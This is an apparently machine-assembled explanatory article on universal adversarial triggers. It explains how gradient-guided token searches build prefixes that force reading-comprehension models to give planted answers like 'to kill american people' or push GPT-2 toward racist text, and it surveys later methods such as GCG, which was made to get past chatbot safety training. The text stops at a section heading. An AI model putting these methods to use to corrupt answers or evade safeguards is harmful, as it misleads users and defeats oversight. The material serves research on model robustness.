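# Universal trigger prefixes that force a chosen answer from reading-comprehension models or steer text generators toward offensive content

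## What is a universal targeted trigger?

A universal trigger is a short, fixed sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that pushes a model toward an output chosen in advance, whatever input it is attached to. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) defined the idea in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* and tested it on three kinds of language system. The first was classifiers, which assign a text one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The second was reading-comprehension models, which answer a question by selecting words from a paragraph. The trigger had to make them select one particular phrase. The third was a text generator, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which continues whatever text it receives. The trigger had to make the continuation resemble a set of racist statements.

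### Tokens, loss and gradients

A token is the unit of text that a model processes. In many older models, each token is a whole word. But Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that new words keep appearing as collections of text grow. Builders of language models therefore now prefer subwords, smaller pieces that can combine into words the training text never contained. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations.

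That arithmetic produces a score for each possible output, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In a later draft chapter of the same book, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give a simplified example with only four possible next words after "So long and thanks for". The scores for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

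Loss measures how far the model is from producing a desired output. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that output. In the toy case, the loss is 0.82 if the desired word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". The loss would be zero if the model gave the desired word a probability of one.

The gradient of the loss gives, for each number that goes into the calculation, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust the model's parameters. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient for the embeddings of the trigger tokens, to learn which changes of wording would make the chosen output more probable. Tokens come from a fixed list, so the attacker can't change one by a small amount, and the search procedure has to work around this limit.

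### How the two models produce an answer

The reading-comprehension attack uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which contains 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as water that falls under gravity, and the right answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". This is called extractive reading comprehension because the model extracts its answer from the paragraph rather than composing one.

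Wallace and colleagues built their triggers against BiDAF, an extractive reader that Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) presented in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. For every word in the paragraph, BiDAF computes the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. The start and end probabilities come from separate softmaxes over the whole paragraph, so each set sums to one. The model then multiplies the start and end probabilities for every pair in which the start does not come after the end, and returns the span with the highest product. For example, if "gravity" has a start probability of 0.6 and an end probability of 0.7, the one-word span "gravity" has a product of 0.42. The training loss is the negative log probability of the true start plus that of the true end.

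An attacker can exploit this output step by adding text to the paragraph, because the model scores the added words as candidate answers, just as it scores the original text. The probabilities have a fixed total, so raising the probability of the added words lowers the probability of the rest of the paragraph.

GPT-2 generates text instead of selecting it from a paragraph. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it on WebText, a dataset of millions of web pages, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Drawing from the whole vocabulary regularly produces odd sentences, because the many rare tokens, though each very improbable, add up to a sizeable share of the total probability. Top-k sampling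 draws only from the k most probable tokens. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used it with k=10 to write short stories. In the toy case above, k=2 would leave only "all" and "the", with probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43.

Radford and colleagues chose k=40 for GPT-2's prompted samples, according to *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020), while Wallace and colleagues chose k=10 for the samples they printed from a larger GPT-2 model. With k=10, only the ten likeliest tokens can appear at each step, so a trigger that changes those ten changes what the model can produce. Each sampled token also becomes part of the input for the next, so the trigger's early effect can continue through the text.

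### Two distinctions

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces the output that the attacker chose beforehand. For example, another question on the weather paragraph is where water droplets collide with ice crystals, and the right answer is "within a cloud". If the model answers "showers", an untargeted attack has succeeded, but an attack with the target "new york", which Wallace and colleagues chose for "where" questions, has failed.

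Attacks can also be either input-specific or universal. The attacker has to make a new input-specific attack for each input, whereas a universal attack makes the same addition to every input. Wallace and colleagues found three unrelated words that, when added to the front of every positive film review, cut a classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

Universal attacks came from research on images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed a single faint pattern for each of six image classifiers. Adding the pattern to validation images changed the classifier's label on 78% to 94% of them, depending on the network. The attack was untargeted. Most of the altered images received one of a few dominant labels, but the researchers had not chosen those labels. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, then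 made a universal attack that was also targeted, using a printable sticker designed to make classifiers report "toaster". One network labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence, then "toaster" with 99% confidence once the sticker lay on the table.

### The objective

Wallace and colleagues carried the universal, targeted attack over to text. In lighter notation than theirs, the objective is

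$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \big[ L(y, f(z; x)) \big]$$

From the inside outward, it reads as follows:

- $x$ is an ordinary input, such as a film review, and $z$ is a candidate trigger. The semicolon joins them, with the trigger in front.
- $f$ is the model, and $f(z; x)$ is its output on the joined text.
- $y$ is the output that the attacker wants, and $L$ is the loss, which is low when the model gives $y$ a high probability.
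- $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}$ is the expected value, in practice an average, over inputs drawn from a distribution $D$.
- $\arg\min$ picks out $z^{*}$, the trigger for which that average is lowest.

Including $y$ makes the attack targeted, and averaging over inputs makes it universal. Without the average, the attacker would only need $f(z; x) = y$ for one input. Brown and colleagues had optimised their sticker in the same way, averaging over photographs and over the sticker's position, size and rotation.

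A trigger with a lower average loss can succeed less often. Suppose there are two inputs and two candidate triggers. Trigger A gives the target a probability of 0.9 on the first input and 0.01 on the second, for an average loss of 2.36. Trigger B gives it a probability of 0.3 on both, for an average loss of 1.20, so minimizing the loss selects B. But B may never produce the target if some other output is more probable on both inputs, while A succeeds on one of the two. Because the loss is only a proxy for success that can be minimized using gradients, researchers measure success separately with the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted.

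"Universal" means that the attacker uses the same trigger every time, not that the trigger always works. On BiDAF, the main reading-comprehension triggers succeeded on between about a third and a half of the questions. Each was built for one kind of question ("why", "who", "when" or "where"), so $D$ covers any paragraph but only questions of that kind.

The two harder tasks require changes to the formula. For a reading-comprehension model, $y$ is the desired answer, a span within the trigger itself, and the loss is the sum of the cross-entropies for the span's start and end. For GPT-2, a set of target texts replaces the single $y$, because no short prefix could make a fluent generator write one exact sentence after every possible input.

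### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017) had already added text to SQuAD paragraphs in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, to test whether models with good scores understood the text or only matched words. They left the question and the original paragraph unchanged and added one sentence at the end. The sentence looked relevant but did not answer the question, so the correct answer stayed the same.

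Their main method, AddSent, starts from a question, such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" A program first swaps key words for antonyms or close neighbours, changing "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign". It then picks a fake answer of the same grammatical or semantic type as the true one, from a list with one entry for each of 26 types; here the entry is "Central Park". About fifty hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five crowdworkers each write a grammatically corrected version, and three more discard any version that is ungrammatical or answers the question. Finally, AddSent runs the model on every remaining version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

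Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer and gives partial credit. For example, "under gravity" in place of "gravity" scores 0.67. On 1,000 SQuAD questions, AddSent lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75% to 36%. Human scores fell only from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because AddSent keeps the worst of several attempts and so picks up ordinary mistakes. With AddOneSent, a variant that adds one approved sentence picked at random, people scored 89.2. This variant requires no access to the model, yet it lowered the single BiDAF model's score from 75.5 to 45.7.

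A second method, AddAny, ignores grammar and produces gibberish. It starts with ten random common words and changes them one at a time. For each position, it tries other common words and words from the question, then keeps whichever word most lowers the model's expected F1, calculated from its answer probabilities. AddAny reduced average F1 on four models from 75.7% to 6.7%.

AddSent and AddAny are not universal. AddSent builds its sentence from the question, so a sentence about NBC's television division is no use against a question about rainfall. AddOneSent doesn't need a model, but it uses the same question-based sentences. AddAny runs a new search for each question, which can take thousands of queries to the model.

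It is less clear whether the attacks were targeted. AddSent plants a specific fake answer, which is very close to a target span, and in 96.6% of the cases where a model went wrong, the model took its answer from the added sentence. But the fake answer varied with the type of the true one, and an attack could count even if the model didn't return the fake answer. For example, one question was about how Kenya curbs corruption. AddSent added a sentence about Tanzania curbing corruption, and the model answered "corruption". Jia and Liang counted this as a failure like any other, because they wanted to know how often models go wrong and had no particular answer to promote.

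### The threat model

Wallace and colleagues assume that the attacker has white-box access while building the trigger, meaning access to the model's parameters and gradients. AddAny needs only the model's answer probabilities, but it needs them again for every new question. A universal trigger only has to be built once. Other people can then copy and use it without access to the model's internals or any skill in machine learning. Brown and colleagues had made the same point about their sticker, which one person can design and any number of people can print.

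An attacker may not need access to the target model to build a trigger, because universal attacks often transfer, meaning they also work on models that weren't used to build them. The image pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for one network changed more than half of the labels on each of the five others they tested. An attacker could therefore train a substitute model on similar data, build a trigger on that model, and try the trigger on a system whose parameters are secret.

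The attacker must still get the trigger into the input. For reading comprehension, Wallace and colleagues imagine someone who edits a web page so that a search engine or home assistant answering questions from it gives a malicious or vulgar reply. This is plausible because a page's owner can put anything on it. With GPT-2, the trigger has to come before the user's text, so the attacker must control the start of the input, or the user must paste the trigger in deliberately. In both cases, a person who looked at the input would probably notice a string of nonsense. That protects only systems whose inputs somebody checks, and many systems run without such checks, as Brown and colleagues observed of image classifiers.

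## How is a trigger found?

GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are more than 10²⁸ possible six-token triggers, too many to try. Even testing every replacement once at each of the six positions would take about 300,000 runs of the model on a batch of inputs. Wallace and colleagues avoid most of those runs by using the gradient to shortlist promising tokens, then running the model to measure the loss only for those.

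### The search, step by step

1. **Choose a length.** Longer triggers work better, but shorter ones are harder to notice. In the attack on positive film reviews, one added word cut the classifier's accuracy to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%.
2. **Start from a neutral text.** The search begins with a repeated common token, such as "the the the", and attaches it to every input.
3. **Average the gradient over a batch.** The attacker computes the gradient for each trigger token's embedding on every input in the batch. The average of these gradients guides the next change.
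4. **Rank the replacements.** For each position in the trigger, a formula estimates how much every token in the vocabulary would change the loss. The search keeps the best few, for example 20.
5. **Score the shortlist.** The attacker puts the shortlisted tokens into the trigger, runs the model on the batch, and keeps whichever trigger has the lowest real loss.
6. **Repeat** with the new trigger until it settles. In the film-review attack, "the the the" became "zoning tapping fiennes".

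The starting text mattered little. Wallace and colleagues also tried starting from the token closest to the average embedding and got similar results. Several random starts ended at similar losses, which they took as a sign that many effective triggers exist.

Only the loss changes from task to task. For reading comprehension, the search also keeps the words of the target answer fixed and changes only the words around them.

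### The ranking rule

The formula in step 4 comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a news classifier that reads text letter by letter. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label for a story from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). Finding such a change by trial would mean running the classifier once for every possible letter at every position. *HotFlip* estimates the effect of all these changes from one forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

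The estimate is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as if it were a flat slope around the current point. Let $e$ be the embedding of the current token, $e'$ the embedding of a candidate, and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $e$. Then

$$L(e') \approx L(e) + (e' - e)^{\top} g = L(e) + e'^{\top} g - e^{\top} g$$

Here $e'^{\top} g$ is a dot product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two lists of numbers. $L(e)$ and $e^{\top} g$ are the same for every candidate, so they don't affect the ranking, and the best candidate is the one whose embedding has the lowest dot product with the gradient. Computing that dot product for the whole vocabulary takes less computation than one forward pass in all the models that Wallace and colleagues attacked.

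Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current token is at (1, 0), and the gradient is (0.5, −1). The current token's dot product with the gradient is 0.5, so each estimated change is the candidate's dot product minus 0.5.

| Candidate embedding | Dot product with gradient | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −1 | −1.5 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.5 | −1 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | −0.5 |

The rule puts (0, 1) first. All three candidates look better than the current token.

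The gradient in this example could be the average for a batch of two inputs, with gradients (1.5, −1) and (−0.5, −1). The estimated change for (−1, 0) is −3 on the first input but +1 on the second, so this token would help with the first and hurt with the second. For (0, 1), the changes are −2.5 and −0.5. An attacker who cared only about the first input would choose (−1, 0), but averaging favours (0, 1) because it helps with both.

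Ebrahimi and colleagues write the rule with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the chosen token's position and a 0 everywhere else. This gives the same ranking, because multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table picks out that token's embedding. The sign is different because HotFlip is untargeted, so it looks for the change that most raises the loss on the correct label rather than the one that most lowers the loss on a chosen output.

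HotFlip edits the input itself, so its changes must preserve the text's meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted it to whole words, they allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech. They also excluded very common words. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. A trigger is added to the input and has no meaning to preserve, so it can use nearly the whole vocabulary. But Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their film-review triggers, since adding "amazing" to a negative review would be a trivial way to change its label.

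### Why the shortlist needs a second scoring

The Taylor estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing one token with another is rarely a small change. Suppose that the real loss in the example, for an embedding $(a, b)$, is $0.5(a-1) - b + b^2$ plus a constant. Its gradient at (1, 0) is still (0.5, −1), but the estimate leaves out the upward curve from the $b^2$ term. The real change for (0, 1) is −0.5, not −1.5, and for (2, 1) the loss rises by 0.5. The best candidate is now (−1, 0), with a real change of −1, exactly as estimated. It is also the furthest of the three from the current token, so the size of the error depends on how much the loss curves between the two tokens, not just on distance.

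The top-ranked candidate here is (0, 1), but a search that measured the real loss of the top two would pick (−1, 0) instead.

The estimate for each position can also be wrong because it assumes that the rest of the trigger stays the same. Two replacements that each lower the loss alone can still work badly together. Running the model on the complete trigger catches this.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how noisy the ranking can be. They studied GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a 2023 search method that uses the same kind of estimate, and used it to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For 50 features, they sampled replacements from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and recorded which ones improved the prompt. Improvements were almost as common low on this list as near the top,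 although the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. When they drew replacements from the model's own next-word predictions instead, they found many improvements that the gradient had ranked poorly. The tokens it had ranked lowest were mostly punctuation and formatting.

Some of these features respond to a single token, which probably makes them harder to find by gradient than a trigger for a class label. The noise may therefore be smaller in other tasks. Still, Wallace and colleagues found that the second scoring mattered for triggers as well. They built five-word triggers against a film-review classifier, and testing more candidates at each position, with everything else unchanged, greatly improved the results.

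### Beam search

After scoring the shortlist for one position, the simplest search keeps only the best trigger and moves on to the next position. This can discard a good combination too early. Suppose the best first word brings the loss to 2.0 and the runner-up brings it to 2.1. If the best second word for each then lowers the loss to 1.6 and 1.2, respectively, the runner-up was the better start, but the search has already dropped it.

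Beam search keeps several partial candidates instead of one. Wallace and colleagues work through the trigger from left to right. At each position, they combine every trigger in the beam with each of the $k$ shortlisted tokens, measure the actual loss of each resulting trigger on the current batch, and keep the best few. With a beam size of 1, this is the same as the simple search.

A wider beam considerably improved the attack on the reading-comprehension model for "who" questions with the target answer "donald trump", but brought little or no improvement in classification. Wallace and colleagues did not test why, but one plausible reason is that a single word can already achieve much of the effect against a classifier, whereas the words on both sides of a planted answer have to work in combination. Beam search can still help against classifiers under other conditions. With a beam of 10,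 HotFlip fooled the news classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence, and it did better than a greedy search. However, HotFlip built a separate attack for each text and ranked its beams by summed gradient estimates, without measuring the real loss of every candidate.

Wallace and colleagues used these settings:

| Attack | Starting trigger | Candidates per position | Beam size |
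|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, word by word | "the the the" | 20 | 1 |
| Film reviews, character by character | "aaaa" | 20 | 3 |
| Inference between two sentences | "the" | 40 | 1 |
| SQuAD | "the", repeated | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-2 | "a a a a a a" | 100 | 1 |

These settings limit the computation the search needs. A ten-word SQuAD trigger with a two-word target leaves eight words to choose. The first requires 20 runs on the batch and each of the other seven requires 100, so one pass through the trigger takes about 720 runs. For GPT-2, one pass takes about 600, compared with the 300,000 needed to test every replacement. Wallace and colleagues chose small values because they had few graphics processors, and they expected larger ones to give stronger triggers, so the published results don't show the most this kind of search can do.

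### Tokens that change when someone types them

An attacker has to supply the trigger as text, and because GPT-2 uses sub-word tokens rather than whole words, its tokenizer may split that text into different tokens from the ones the search chose. For example, if the search puts "the" and "me" together without a space, the tokenizer may turn them into the single token "theme". The model then receives a different input from the one whose loss the attacker measured.

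Wallace and colleagues therefore convert the trigger back to text and tokenize it again after each replacement. This rarely affected the search because their triggers were short, usually three to six sub-word tokens.

One of their film-review classifiers used ELMo, which computes a word's embedding from the sentence around it, so there was no fixed table of word embeddings to rank. They searched over single characters instead, because ELMo's character embeddings don't depend on context. They allowed only letters, punctuation and similar ordinary symbols. One four-character nonsense word reduced the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

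### An alternative that converged more slowly

Wallace and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent. This method moves the embedding a small step against the gradient, to $e - \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The new point usually isn't the embedding of any token, so the method then replaces it with the nearest token embedding.

In the two-number example, a step size of 0.5 moves the current embedding from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.5). The nearest token is still the one at (1, 0), so the token doesn't change. A step size of 1 moves the embedding to (0.5, 1), where the nearest token is the one at (0, 1). A method that returns to a real token after every step can therefore stall if its steps are too short. The Taylor ranking has no step size to tune, since it compares all tokens directly. Wallace and colleagues found that it converged faster and used it in all their experiments.

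### ARCA: gradients from random tokens

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) keeps the two-stage search but changes the estimate. Its algorithm, ARCA (autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent), searches for a prompt and an output together. The model must complete the prompt with that output, and the pair must score well on a criterion the auditor sets, such as a French prompt with an English continuation. ARCA changes one token at a time and holds the others fixed. It doesn't average over inputs, so it isn't a universal attack.

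The 2019 search takes its gradient at the token currently in the trigger. ARCA instead draws $k$ random tokens $v_1, \ldots, v_k$ from the vocabulary, puts each in turn into the position it is updating, and computes a gradient $g_j$ for each. It then ranks every candidate $v$ by

$$e_v^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} g_j\Big)$$

As before, each of the $k$ Taylor approximations equals $e_v^{\top} g_j$ plus a constant that doesn't depend on $v$, so the constants don't affect the ranking. The model can process all $k$ versions as one batch. Jones and colleagues used 32 gradients and re-scored 32 candidates, the most their hardware could reliably hold in memory.

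The curved loss from the earlier example shows why this can help. Its gradient is (0.5, −1) at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but (0.5, 1) at (0, 1) and (2, 1). If the random draw picks each of the four tokens once, the average gradient is (0.5, 0). The estimated changes are then −1 for (−1, 0), −0.5 for (0, 1) and +0.5 for (2, 1), which match the real changes exactly. The match is exact because the example is so small, but it illustrates the conjecture by Jones and colleagues that a single gradient describes the loss only near one token, while an average is less noisy and describes the loss better across the vocabulary.

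ARCA found a prompt for a fixed target output more often than AutoPrompt, which descends from the 2019 search and uses one gradient at the current token. Because the output was fixed, averaging was the only change to the estimate that could affect the ranking. The result therefore supports the conjecture.

ARCA's other change matters when the output can vary too. The gradient at an output token shows how that token affects the probability of later tokens, but not how probable the token itself is given the preceding text. So the gradient of the output's log-probability is zero at the last output token, which has no later tokens to affect. A single forward pass gives the exact probability of every possible token at a given position, so ARCA adds the logarithm of this probability to the gradient estimate, then measures the full objective on the best candidates.

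*GlitchMiner* (2024) searches for glitch tokens, which cause a language model to behave abnormally. It considers only candidates close to the current token because the Taylor estimate is most accurate there.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

GCG is the closest current relative of the 2019 search. As Cardoso and colleagues describe it, each round uses the gradient to shortlist tokens, picks a random position, samples replacements for it from the shortlist, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. Zou and colleagues introduced GCG to get past the safety training of chatbots, but researchers also use it to study models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), for example, uses it to find the responses that a reward model (a model that grades answers during training) scores highest or lowest. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation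 through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses HotFlip's formula defensively, to choose the word changes in a model's written reasoning that would most harm another model trained on that reasoning without permission.

Other methods don't use gradients. BEAST is a beam search that lengthens a prompt one token at a time, drawing candidates from the model's own predictions, so it requires only forward passes. Cardoso and colleagues found that it tended to succeed where GCG failed, and vice versa. Their method, ADAPT, starts with a beam search and then alternates between gradient-guided replacements and replacements drawn from the model's predictions. ADAPT activated the chosen feature more strongly than GCG in 70.4% of 486 cases, and more strongly than BEAST in 84.0%. They also found that GCG runs from the same starting prompt often produced quite different results, unlike the restarts in the 2019 trigger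 search.

A third approach delays the choice of real tokens. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) represents each position as an adjustable mixture of all tokens in the vocabulary, which ordinary gradient methods can optimise. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) searches freely among embeddings and finds the nearest real tokens only at the end, testing each with a forward pass. Both methods are designed to reconstruct text that a model has already processed.

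Restricting the search to real tokens still makes it less effective. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searched for 20 tokens that would make a small model answer in German when added to a prompt. A variant of GCG did worse than a search over soft tokens, which are embeddings that need not match any entry in the vocabulary. At the standard strength setting, soft tokens produced German answers to 29 of 30 prompts on one model and 28 of 30 on another. However, nobody can type a soft token into a web page or a chat window.

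## How does a trigger make a reading-comprehension model give a chosen answer?

The attacker writes the chosen answer into the trigger and searches for surrounding words that make the BiDAF model select it. Wallace and colleagues did this for "why", "who", "when" and "where" questions, with one target answer for each type.

### The words around the answer

Each trigger is ten tokens long, a length that Wallace and colleagues took from Jia and Liang's nonsense sequences. The search keeps the words of the target answer fixed, because otherwise it could lower the loss by replacing them with an easier answer.

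For "when" questions, the target answer was "january 2014", and the search returned the trigger "; its time about january 2014 when may did british", with four tokens on each side of the target. For "why" questions, the target was "to kill american people", and the trigger was "why how ; known because : to kill american people", with all six other tokens before the target. Wallace and colleagues don't explain why the target comes last in this trigger but in the middle of the others.

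The finished trigger goes in front of the paragraph, and the same ten tokens must work on very different questions. For example, SQuAD's *Nikola Tesla* page includes questions about who employed Tesla in the 1880s (Thomas Edison), who influenced him at school (Martin Sekulić) and who gave him money to go to Prague (two of his uncles). The "who" trigger is meant to change all three answers to "donald trump", and to do the same for articles on other subjects. Unlike Jia and Liang's sentences, which borrow words from each question, a universal trigger can reuse only the question word, because it is the only word that all questions of a type share.

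### The span loss

Let $i$ be the position of the target's first word and $j$ the position of its last word. For one paragraph and one question, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_{\text{start}}(i) - \log p_{\text{end}}(j)$$

where $p_{\text{start}}$ and $p_{\text{end}}$ are BiDAF's start and end probabilities.

This is BiDAF's training loss with the target in place of the true answer. Because the trigger comes first, $i$ and $j$ are the same for every paragraph. They are 7 and 10 for "why" questions, and 5 and 6 for the other three types.

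The sum of the two terms is the negative logarithm of the product $p_{\text{start}}(i)\,p_{\text{end}}(j)$, and BiDAF ranks spans by this product. A lower loss therefore always means a higher score for the target, but to be chosen, the target must score higher than every other span. This is certain if its product is above 0.5 (a loss below 0.69), because its start and end probabilities must then each be above 0.5, and no other word can have a higher one. If the product is lower, the outcome depends on how the model divides the remaining probability.

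### How the other words change the score

Since the target's words are fixed, the search can only raise their probabilities through the effect of the surrounding text. BiDAF's design, as Seo and colleagues describe it, gives that text several ways to have an effect:

1. BiDAF runs an LSTM (long short-term memory network) over the paragraph in both directions. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and carries information forward, so the numbers that represent each word come to depend on the words before and after it. The word "because" therefore changes the representation of a target that follows it.
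2. The model compares every word in the paragraph with every word in the question. It then gives each paragraph word a weighted mixture of the question's words, in which the most similar ones count most.
3. It also works in the other direction. For each paragraph word, it takes the highest similarity to any question word, and a softmax turns these values into weights that add up to one. The model uses the weights to make a single summary of the paragraph and combines that summary with the representation of every word. A trigger word that closely matches a question word takes some of this weight, so it can affect the scores of words far away from it.
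4. Further LSTM layers process the result before the model computes the start and end probabilities.

Wallace and colleagues didn't measure how much each of these steps contributes.

### An example

In one example from Wallace and colleagues, a paragraph begins "For exercise, Tesla walked between 8 to 10 miles per day." When asked "Why did he walk?", the model answered "exercise" without the trigger and "to kill american people" with it.

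Suppose the trigger comes before this paragraph and the model produces the following probabilities. The numbers are made up, but the calculation is the one BiDAF uses.

| Span | Start probability | End probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "exercise" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| The target | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| From the target's first word to "exercise" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The model returns the target, with a loss of 1.49. A span can't start at "exercise" and end at the target's last word, because it would end before it started.

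The third row shows how an attack can nearly work. If the two end probabilities were swapped, with 0.40 for the target's last word and 0.45 for "exercise", the target's product would be 0.20 and the longer span's would be 0.225. The model would then return the planted phrase followed by "for exercise". A listener would still hear the whole phrase, but Wallace and colleagues would count this as a failure because they required an exact match with the target. Their success rates may therefore understate how often the planted words appeared in an answer.

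Jia and Liang observed long spans of this kind. When their distracting sentences made a single BiDAF model go wrong, 5.0% of its answers were more than 29 words long, longer than any correct answer in SQuAD's development set. They attributed this to the added sentence moving the end of the answer but not the start. They added their sentences after the paragraph, so the long answers began in the original text and ended in the added sentence.

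In the printed Tesla example, the trigger comes after the paragraph, whereas in the main experiment it comes before. The trigger is also shorter, with only "why how because" before the target. Wallace and colleagues shortened it by removing tokens to suit another model, which is also the source of the widely quoted 72% success rate in their abstract.

### The experiment

Wallace and colleagues chose BiDAF because it was simple. They lowercased all text and represented words with GloVe, a ready-made table that gives each word one fixed embedding. Without a trigger, the model gave exactly the right answer to 63.5% of the questions in SQuAD's development set, compared with the 67.7% that Seo and colleagues reported for their own single model.

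SQuAD's test set is hidden, so Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on 2,000 examples held out from the training data, then measured success on the development set. Rajpurkar and colleagues had split SQuAD by article, so no article appears in both the training and the development data. A trigger that succeeds on the development set therefore works on articles that the search did not use.

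Wallace and colleagues say they picked all four target answers arbitrarily, including "new york" for "where" questions, and expected other answers to work about as well. The target for "why" questions doesn't appear in SQuAD, so the model can't have learned it as an answer.

Wallace and colleagues tested each trigger only on questions of its own type, so they don't report, for example, what the "why" trigger does to a "when" question. The four types make up less than a quarter of the development set, and there was no trigger for "what" or "how" questions. These gaps matter in practice because someone who plants a trigger on a web page doesn't know what people will ask about it.

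### Results on BiDAF

As a baseline, Wallace and colleagues put the target answer in front of the paragraph with no other words.

| Question type | Questions | Answer alone | Full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6% | 31.6% |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8% | 48.3% |
| When | 713 | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Where | 478 | 16.9% | 46.7% |
| All four, weighted by number of questions | 2,455 | about 18% | about 46% |

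The surrounding tokens account for more than half of the overall success rate, but their contribution varies widely by question type. On "why" questions, the answer alone worked once in 155 attempts and the full trigger worked 49 times, so nearly all of the effect comes from the six added tokens. On "when" questions, a bare date worked more than a quarter of the time, and the eight added tokens raised the success rate by another 15 percentage points. The answer-only baseline is also shorter than the trigger, so this comparison alone can't show how much of the gain comes from the choice of words rather than their number.

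The attack has its lowest success rate on "why" questions, but BiDAF was also worst at these without a trigger. It gave exactly the right answer to 32.3% of them, compared with 72.5% for "who", 80.6% for "when" and 60.0% for "where". With the trigger, it gave the planted answer to "why" questions about as often as it had given exactly the right one without it.

Part of the difficulty is deciding where a "why" answer begins and ends. SQuAD's accepted answers to why the police brought Tesla back to Gospić include both "not having a residence permit" and "for not having a residence permit". BiDAF's average F1 on "why" questions was 64.8, twice its exact-match score, so many of its answers overlapped with the right one but had the wrong boundaries. Some of the 106 failures with the four-word target may also have partly matched the target, but Wallace and colleagues don't report partial matches.

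The search may also have used few "why" questions. If the 2,000 held-out examples had the same mix of questions as the development set, about 30 were "why" questions and about 210 were "who" questions.

To find triggers that would transfer better to other systems, Wallace and colleagues built a second set using two BiDAF models together, which differed only in their random training seed. For "why", the search returned the same trigger as before. The other three did worse on the original BiDAF than the triggers built for it alone, with rates of 34.4% for "who", 39.4% for "when" and 42.9% for "where". The overall rate for the second set was about 37%.

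### Changing the answer without a new search

Wallace and colleagues then replaced the target answer in each trigger and left the rest unchanged. They don't say clearly whether they used the triggers built on one model or those built on two, so the table gives both for comparison.

| Question type | New answer | Original answer, one-model trigger | Original answer, two-model trigger | New answer |
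|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | "bomb in the classroom" | 31.6% | 31.6% | 44.5% |
| Who | "jeff dean" | 48.3% | 34.4% | 40.8% |
| When | "april 2015" | 44.0% | 39.4% | 45.3% |
| Where | "los angeles" | 46.7% | 42.9% | 49.2% |

The uncertainty changes the direction of the result only for "who", where the new name did worse than the original in the one-model trigger but better than the original in the two-model trigger. The other three rates rose either way. Across all four types, the new answers succeeded about 44% of the time, although the search had never used them.

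The trigger tokens around the chosen answer work as a template. Someone with a working trigger can substitute a different answer without accessing the model or repeating the search.

The test was fairly easy, though, because each new answer had the same number of words as the old one and was of the same type: a person for a person, a city for a city, a month and year for a month and year. Wallace and colleagues don't report trying a city in the "who" trigger, or a long answer in place of a short one.

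Oddly, the "why" trigger did much better with an answer it wasn't built for, and grammar may be one reason. Rajpurkar and colleagues classified 31.8% of the answers in SQuAD's development set as common noun phrases, like "bomb in the classroom", and only 3.7% as clauses. Their example of a clause, "to avoid trivialization", has the same form as the original target. But those figures cover all questions, and clauses are probably more common among answers to "why" questions.

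### Front or end of the paragraph

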